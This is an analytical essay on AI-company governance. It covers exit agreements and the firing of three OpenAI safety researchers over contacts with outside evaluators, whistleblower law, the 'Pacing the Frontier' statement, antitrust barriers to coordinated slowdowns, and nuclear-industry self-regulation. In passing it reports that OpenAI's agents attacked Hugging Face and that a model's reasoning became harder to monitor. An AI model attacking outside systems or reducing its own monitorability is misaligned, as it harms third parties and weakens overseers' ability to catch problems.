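### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A company can also try to control people who have already left. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees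 from the promise.

If the clause had stayed in force, researchers who resigned or were dismissed would have lost their access and still not been free to speak. They could hardly have remained full members of a community of practice, because members are supposed to tell one another when someone's work is not good enough, and OpenAI's work was among the most worth discussing.

The following month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside the company and with the public without retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence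 risks*, 2024). They also asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They explained that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

The independent organisation is the most interesting item on the signatories' list, because a body like METR might have filled the role. But the signatories had in mind people with concerns to report, and did not ask for the right to discuss an unfinished experiment with a friend at Redwood Research.

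Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, senators then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have deterred staff from reporting risks to regulators.

An earlier dispute resembles the one in 2026 more closely. In April 2024, Silicon UK relayed a report that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had previously sent the board a memo about the company's poor security, and that OpenAI told him it would not have fired him without the memo. Aschenbrenner thought he was asking peers for comments, as academics routinely do,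 but the company considered it a leak.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the three dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. The table combines the letter with each researcher's social media posts.

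| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied monitorability, co-wrote the company's safety strategy, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still working out |
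| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

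Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, and hundreds of her colleagues took it up in a petition.

The three recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. They also said it should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models and not go ahead with developments that reduce monitorability further, as long as the company relies on monitoring for safety. Finally, they recommended that OpenAI support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

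OpenAI replied publicly the next day, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

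Later in October, the *Wall Street Journal* published a fuller account, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. The investigation reportedly began when OpenAI tried to trace the source of the September article about Astra's design. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, and OpenAI suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs.

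Greenblatt had helped write the 2025 position paper on monitorability, as had Korbak and Balesni, so he was hardly a stranger. In Wenger's terms, the researchers were talking to a competent peer about their common domain. A security team could also correctly say that they were discussing a secret design with a prominent outside critic.

The three say they were not the source of the September article and wrote that it had undermined their efforts to agree limits with other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

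### Norms that changed, or rules that the three broke?

OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what they shared or who received it. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the *Journal* wrote about model designs. If the Signal messages have disappeared, neither side can easily prove what was in them.

Korbak and colleagues argue only that they followed the working norms of the time, while OpenAI was still inventing its policies for an unprecedented investigation. If conduct that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October, everyone still at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Balesni's account gives this argument some force, because he says board members and top executives knew he was negotiating with competitors, which meant talking to them, and seemed to support it.

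OpenAI's case rests on the fact that a company cannot take back a leaked secret. It also had reason to worry about security, because a few weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms. Balesni took care to remove sensitive details, which means he decided, at least some of the time, what counted as sensitive. People can make that judgement honestly and still get it wrong. The minimill staff who gave away their rolling technique presumably meant no harm either. An employer that no longer trusts someone's judgement about what is sensitive has a reason to dismiss them that is unrelated to silencing them.

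Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence which account is closer to the truth. A written policy dated before the conversations would support OpenAI's account, especially if the company had disciplined other people for similar contact. Evidence that colleagues had done the same with their managers' approval and kept their jobs would support the three dismissed employees. OpenAI may also have dismissed the three for different reasons, since opening an executive's email has little to do with talking to METR.

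Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked for some of this evidence in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom and why it warranted dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

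Critics saw hypocrisy in the timing of the dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that on 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president signed an accord at the White House in which developers promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. But the company's promise to give METR access does not entitle each employee to decide what to tell METR.

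The worst of the researchers' fears about METR did not come true. In mid-November OpenAI announced that it had agreed terms with four embedded assessors, including METR and Balesni's former colleagues at Apollo Research. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. So the company continued to work with outsiders, under agreements between organisations that allow an evaluator to examine a model. It is harder to imagine a contract that would cover ringing Greenblatt one evening to ask whether an odd result means anything, yet much of the learning in Wenger's examples happens in conversations like that.

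Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Such uncertainty can do more damage than a strict rule. Suppose that losing the job would be 1,000 times as bad for a researcher as a conversation with an outside colleague is good. The researcher will stop calling once the chance that a call ends in dismissal is greater than one in 1,000. Under a clear rule, only forbidden calls carry that risk, but when nobody knows the rule, every call seems to carry it. That includes calls the company would have welcomed, so the company would also gain from clear rules. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how OpenAI's staff responded.

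### What the law protects

Casar's letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", but in their own letter they describe doing jobs that required them to talk to outsiders. American and European law protects whistleblowers much better than it protects people having professional conversations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The three would probably have qualified. A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.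 The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers may not punish such reports or use contracts to prevent them.

This list does not include reports to METR, to Greenblatt or to a researcher at Google DeepMind. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, as saying that California's protections in general cover disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations.

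US federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who report dangers that break no existing law. But it too concerns reports to regulators, to Congress or within the company. If it had been law in September 2026, it would have protected Balesni in warning a senator that Astra was dangerous, but not in working out with a counterpart at Anthropic what both companies should promise.

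The European Union's rules are broader in that they sometimes protect people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. These protections come from a 2019 whistleblower directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to reports of breaches of the Act. The employee must still be reporting a breach of the law. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is outside the directive, but its own whistleblowing law also protects reports of wrongdoing or danger.

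Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private organisations, and there is a good case for this. Anyone can found a safety organisation, including a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and a court would have trouble telling a useful exchange between colleagues from a leak. However, the existing laws protect researchers only once they have something alarming to report. Researchers often need to talk to outsiders earlier, to find out whether a strange result is a danger. A junior researcher who sees a model behave oddly may not have "reasonable cause to believe" it is dangerous until a more experienced colleague elsewhere says they have seen it too.

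Companies could fill part of the gap with their own rules naming the organisations and subjects that staff may discuss freely. This is close to what the three asked of OpenAI in their last recommendation. Such rules would give researchers a permission that the company could withdraw, rather than a right.

### What a researcher keeps after leaving

It could be objected that dismissal matters little to the community, because it ends a job but leaves the person's skills, friends and reputation intact. On this view the three are as much members as before. Their peers read the letter they published, and California's ban on non-compete clauses allows them to join a rival the next day. Departures from OpenAI have even strengthened other organisations. Fortune (2024) reported that October that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike, who had helped to lead its work on controlling very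 powerful AI, had both left for Anthropic that year. The data scientist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

These cases show that people can leave a company without leaving the community, but all three men appear to have left voluntarily. Someone dismissed for mishandling secrets may be less welcome. Evaluators have a particular reason to hesitate over hiring such a person, because they can work only if developers trust them with confidential information. If an evaluator hired Korbak, OpenAI might be more reluctant to give it access. If so, an employer can make someone less useful to the rest of the community without meaning to.

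People who leave can also say things that employees can't. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), Coxon had worked at the two companies for three years and thought that both cared more about beating each other than about safety. The posts drew more than 100 million views. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits them with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation.

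Coxon worked on pretraining, so the warning did not come from a safety researcher defending a professional norm. But staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) identifies this as the difference from earlier resignations. Employees can evidently agree in public that the whole industry is reckless. The disputes at OpenAI were about information, and a developer may well be more willing to let employees express general opinions than share specific facts.

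A researcher who leaves loses access to the models and influence inside the company. Korbak can keep thinking about why Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, but he can no longer run experiments on its internal workings unless OpenAI lets him. His knowledge will also go out of date quickly as OpenAI replaces its models. Balesni had been talking with OpenAI's executives and board about a commitment between companies. He can still argue for one, but he can't promise anything on OpenAI's behalf or learn from casual conversation at work which executive objects to it.

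The loss is greater when many people leave at once. Fortune reported in August 2024 that, by Kokotajlo's estimate, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Those who stayed had fewer colleagues to back them in arguments with management, even if the wider community had lost nobody.

The value of an employee's warning depends on whether the company listens. According to Casar's letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The employees did not persuade them, but an outsider would have needed to know how OpenAI monitored its tests to give the same warning.

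## Can researchers at rival companies act together on the pace of development?

Staff at any developer who ask for more time for safety work can expect the answer those two OpenAI employees got, because each company fears that a rival will release first. The companies' interests conflict more directly over pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, than over anything else. Yet in July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees took a common position on it.

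### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement, said that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories saw a real risk that AI would then improve too fast for people to understand or control, so the world might "need the option to buy time". But no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

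This is a modest request, since the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet and asked nothing of their employers. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The website listed 1,171 signatories in July. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to a US congressman who supported them (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). A copy of the list from 28 July, saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In October, the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed counted 394 signatories from the company, more than in July, probably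 because the list had kept growing.

Most of these people are probably not safety researchers, because they outnumber the Bloomberg column's estimate of full-time safety staff at four developers by about three to one. The statement therefore shows that a concern of safety researchers had spread to many of their colleagues.

### Why a public list of names matters

Schulman said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that 500 researchers at a company all want a slower pace, but each will say so only if at least 100 others do. If they all stay silent, each may conclude that hardly anyone agrees. A private email telling each of them that most colleagues agree would only partly help, because nobody could tell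 who else had received it. A public list solves this, since everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too.

Signatories' names are more informative than a total count. A researcher at Meta can see that Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, has signed, as have Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the entries on 28 July were anonymous, and readers could learn from these only that some unidentified employee agreed.

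Whether common knowledge can change what companies do depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but their position may be less difficult. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be for a company with one rival.

| Choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
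|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 10 | 2 |
| The company races, and would have preferred a shared slowdown | 8 | 6 |
| The company races, and prefers to pull ahead | 14 | 6 |

In both cases, a company whose rival races gets 2 if it slows down and 6 if it races too, which is the pressure the signatories describe. A company that would prefer a shared slowdown needs only enough confidence that its rival will also slow down. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 8p + 6(1 − p), so the company should slow down when p is above two-thirds. Seeing the rival's chief scientist on a public list might help give it that confidence.

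If the company prefers to pull ahead, the situation is a true prisoner's dilemma. Racing is worth 4 more than slowing, whatever the rival does, so common knowledge doesn't change the company's choice. A government could still change it by imposing a penalty of more than 4 on any company that races, provided it could detect racing. The signatories therefore had good reason to address a government and to ask for technical tools first.

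### Did the staff organise it themselves?

Executives signed alongside their staff. The first twenty names on the website include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. If so, at least one employer influenced the text its employees signed.

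It is still not a management document. The term "pacing" was Jasmine Wang's, so the central idea came from a safety researcher. The signatories also went well beyond the common text in comments they made in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a phrase a company would be unlikely to use.

A signature is weak evidence of a community of practice in Wenger's sense. Signing takes a minute, and the signer need not know or learn from anyone else on the list. An executive's signature also makes it safer for employees to sign, so a long list is weaker evidence that they are willing to take risks. Executives' involvement makes the statement less convincing as a sign of self-organisation, but more useful for influencing companies, because executives can act on the request and most researchers cannot.

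### An earlier letter that put employers on the spot

Staff at rival companies had already acted together that February, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to a news story reposted in Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to agree to what Anthropic had refused, and they wanted their own companies to refuse as well. They too were trying to create common knowledge, because a company that knows its rivals will refuse has less reason to give in.

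Within days, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified work. Altman said the agreement respected limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording was as strict as Anthropic's, and OpenAI soon revised the part on surveillance. The letter may have made OpenAI more eager to show it had secured limits, but it did not produce the joint refusal the signatories wanted.

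The February letter had far fewer signatories than the July statement, but it was a harder test of what staff can achieve, because its signatories asked their employers to turn down a powerful customer while a competitor was free to accept. The July signatories asked a government for something that several of their bosses also wanted. When executives took up the idea of pacing in September, they may have been following their staff or pursuing a policy they already favoured.

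### From the staff's statement to the companies' proposals

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) borrowed the signatories' phrase for a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said action was needed now because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, not that they stop training them.

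Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI later told reporters that the talks had covered pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). At least some of the contact between companies had gone through a safety researcher, Mikita Balesni, who was working on commitments to keep models monitorable until OpenAI dismissed him. But the companies have published no agreement to slow down.

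Anthropic announced the most specific measures on 30 November, which apply only to itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company was delaying the training of a model, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei, its CEO, proposed that a law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

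Critics thought this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching a critical level of capability might take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days for itself but wants 60 to 90 for everyone, which gives some idea of how far a company will go alone.

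### A limit needs a measure

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

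Pachocki suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives a probability of one in eight to each word that comes next, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. More generally, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word or piece of a word. A company could not train a model below a certain perplexity until it had the right safeguards.

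Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models.

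A community of practice is good at working through this kind of disagreement. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement and were now arguing in public, using figures from both companies, about what a careful developer should measure. They could settle on a better measure even if their companies never agreed on a limit, as researchers had already done for monitorability.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
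|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI each have agreements with evaluators |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic has adopted it alone, as an experiment |
| A delay in training the next model | Anthropic has adopted it alone |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Amodei has proposed it |
| Limits on capability that change over time | Altman and Brockman have proposed them |
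| A common measure of capability | OpenAI has proposed one, and Anthropic disputes it |
| International limits | The July signatories asked for the tools, and Amodei has proposed negotiations |

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes it risky for companies to turn these proposals into an agreement (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court first asks whether there was an agreement. A company that decides by itself to delay a model has not made an agreement, so Anthropic's 14-day wait raises little concern.

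If there was an agreement, the court then decides what kind it was. It judges most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts normally condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing the companies' reasons. Two bakeries that agree to sell fewer loaves can't defend the agreement by arguing that people eat too much bread. A court might see a joint pause in the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing or releasing products.

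Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company that relied on this and lost could owe the people it harmed three times their losses.

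Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at every developer with a similar model. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but then they are unlikely to all do so. A contract between them would carry a high risk. Letting a common auditor call the pauses is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

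Sharing safety findings is much less risky legally than agreeing on the pace of development. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI about a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards. Both companies can repair their models and still compete just as hard, and the public gets safer products. A court would normally judge such an exchange under the rule of reason. The risk grows if the conversation turns to release dates or how long each company plans to wait. Company lawyers therefore have a reason, apart from trade secrets, to worry about what researchers discuss with friends at rival developers.

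On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other paying customers, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking for regulation.

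The claim about the July statement looks weak. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly petition the government without breaking the antitrust laws, even for a rule that would limit competition. Employees who ask Washington for tools therefore face less antitrust risk than employees who ask their companies to agree on a pause. But while a public record assures rivals that they all want to slow down, a plaintiff can also quote it against them.

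### What officials said about an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Lehane said the same of OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google, which he compared to airlines' long cooperation on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had different conversations in mind, since airlines share what they learn from accidents but do not agree to reduce their flights.

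Officials in Washington were mostly hostile to the calls for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A month earlier, he had cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). By that standard, a successful slowdown would look like a decline in competition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump dismissed the warnings behind the calls as a hoax.

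Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which was reportedly added to a defence bill (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The exemption would protect exchanges similar to those already made through the Frontier Model Forum, but not an agreement on the pace of development.

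Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not stop customers from suing.

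A law requiring every developer to wait would remove most of the problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. The law would also supply the penalty for defecting that is needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead considered such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

### Who gains from a slower pace?

Sceptics think the companies are trying to protect themselves. Ferguson argued that regulation would raise barriers to new competitors and that an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing approval rules so costly that generic drugmakers can't enter the market. It objects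 especially to letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, which the writer sees as a way to restrict open-source rivals.

Companies may also benefit from the publicity. ABC News quotes Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Experts also told ABC News that Anthropic and OpenAI could present themselves as cautious leaders just when they wanted to raise money on the stock market. Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. Investors evidently either did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice or thought a reputation for caution was worth more.

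Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, before his essay. He said that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also told ABC News that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

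Amodei's reply is more convincing for some of his proposals than for others. A waiting period that applies only to models at the frontier would delay the leaders but not smaller developers, so it is a poor way to keep out competitors. Compulsory safety tests could favour large companies, which can more easily afford them. They could be especially hard on developers of open models, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The employees who signed in July also have a financial interest, since many own shares in their companies. But they asked only for the means to slow everyone down, including their own employers, and did not ask for an antitrust exemption.

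## Have rival firms' specialists kept shared safety standards in other industries?

People who doubt AI companies' motives can point to other hazardous industries that promised to regulate themselves. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose only in industries that the public and the government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Many people now see AI developers similarly.

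Associations of firms set the safety standards in nuclear power and chemicals. Internet engineers and Italian builders are closer to Wenger's communities of practice, because the people who do the work develop their own shared understanding.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to those at Three Mile Island.

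US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, partly to share safety lessons among plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and credits INPO with much of the later improvement. The companies were hostages of each other because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

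INPO is an association of firms, but practitioners do much of its work. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and watch people run and repair it. They judge the plant against standards of good practice that go beyond legal requirements, and INPO rates it from 1 (best) to 5. The visitors also take home good ideas they see, an official version of the exchange that the steel engineers carried on by telephone.

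INPO does not make its ratings public, but its president has presented each company's ratings to the industry's chief executives at their yearly meeting. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when setting premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

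INPO had less influence on its own. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The owner needed the NRC's permission to restart it, which gave the company a strong reason to listen to INPO. The following January, INPO's president wrote to the owner condemning its management, and within months the company's chairman and president had both left.

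A company can profit from neglecting safety even when an accident would hurt it along with its competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty companies each run a reactor, and one of them saves 10 by putting off a repair. The delay makes an accident slightly more likely, and because the government might then close every reactor, it costs each company an expected 1. The company that delays still comes out 9 ahead, but the other forty-nine lose 49 between them, so they have good reason to pay for inspectors who will catch such delays. Nuclear operators in the United States do share losses, because the law requires every reactor operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds what the plant's own insurance covers.

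Companies have less reason to keep shared safety standards if an accident at one sends its customers to the others. Most utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so they could not win customers from the owner of Three Mile Island. AI developers sell similar products to the same people, so a developer might gain more from a rival's accident than it loses.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble in running a plant, fell steeply during the 1980s, but it is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Rees draws on close knowledge of one industry and on what people in it believed had changed their behaviour, but this evidence cannot separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

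Critics thought the NRC was a weak regulator. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC chief who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* notes complaints that the NRC was slow to detect declining performance at plants. The Union began monitoring ten plants itself because it felt it couldn't rely on the agency. These criticisms suggest that INPO was not backed by a consistently strict regulator. Even so, plant owners could not dismiss the threat of closure after Peach Bottom.

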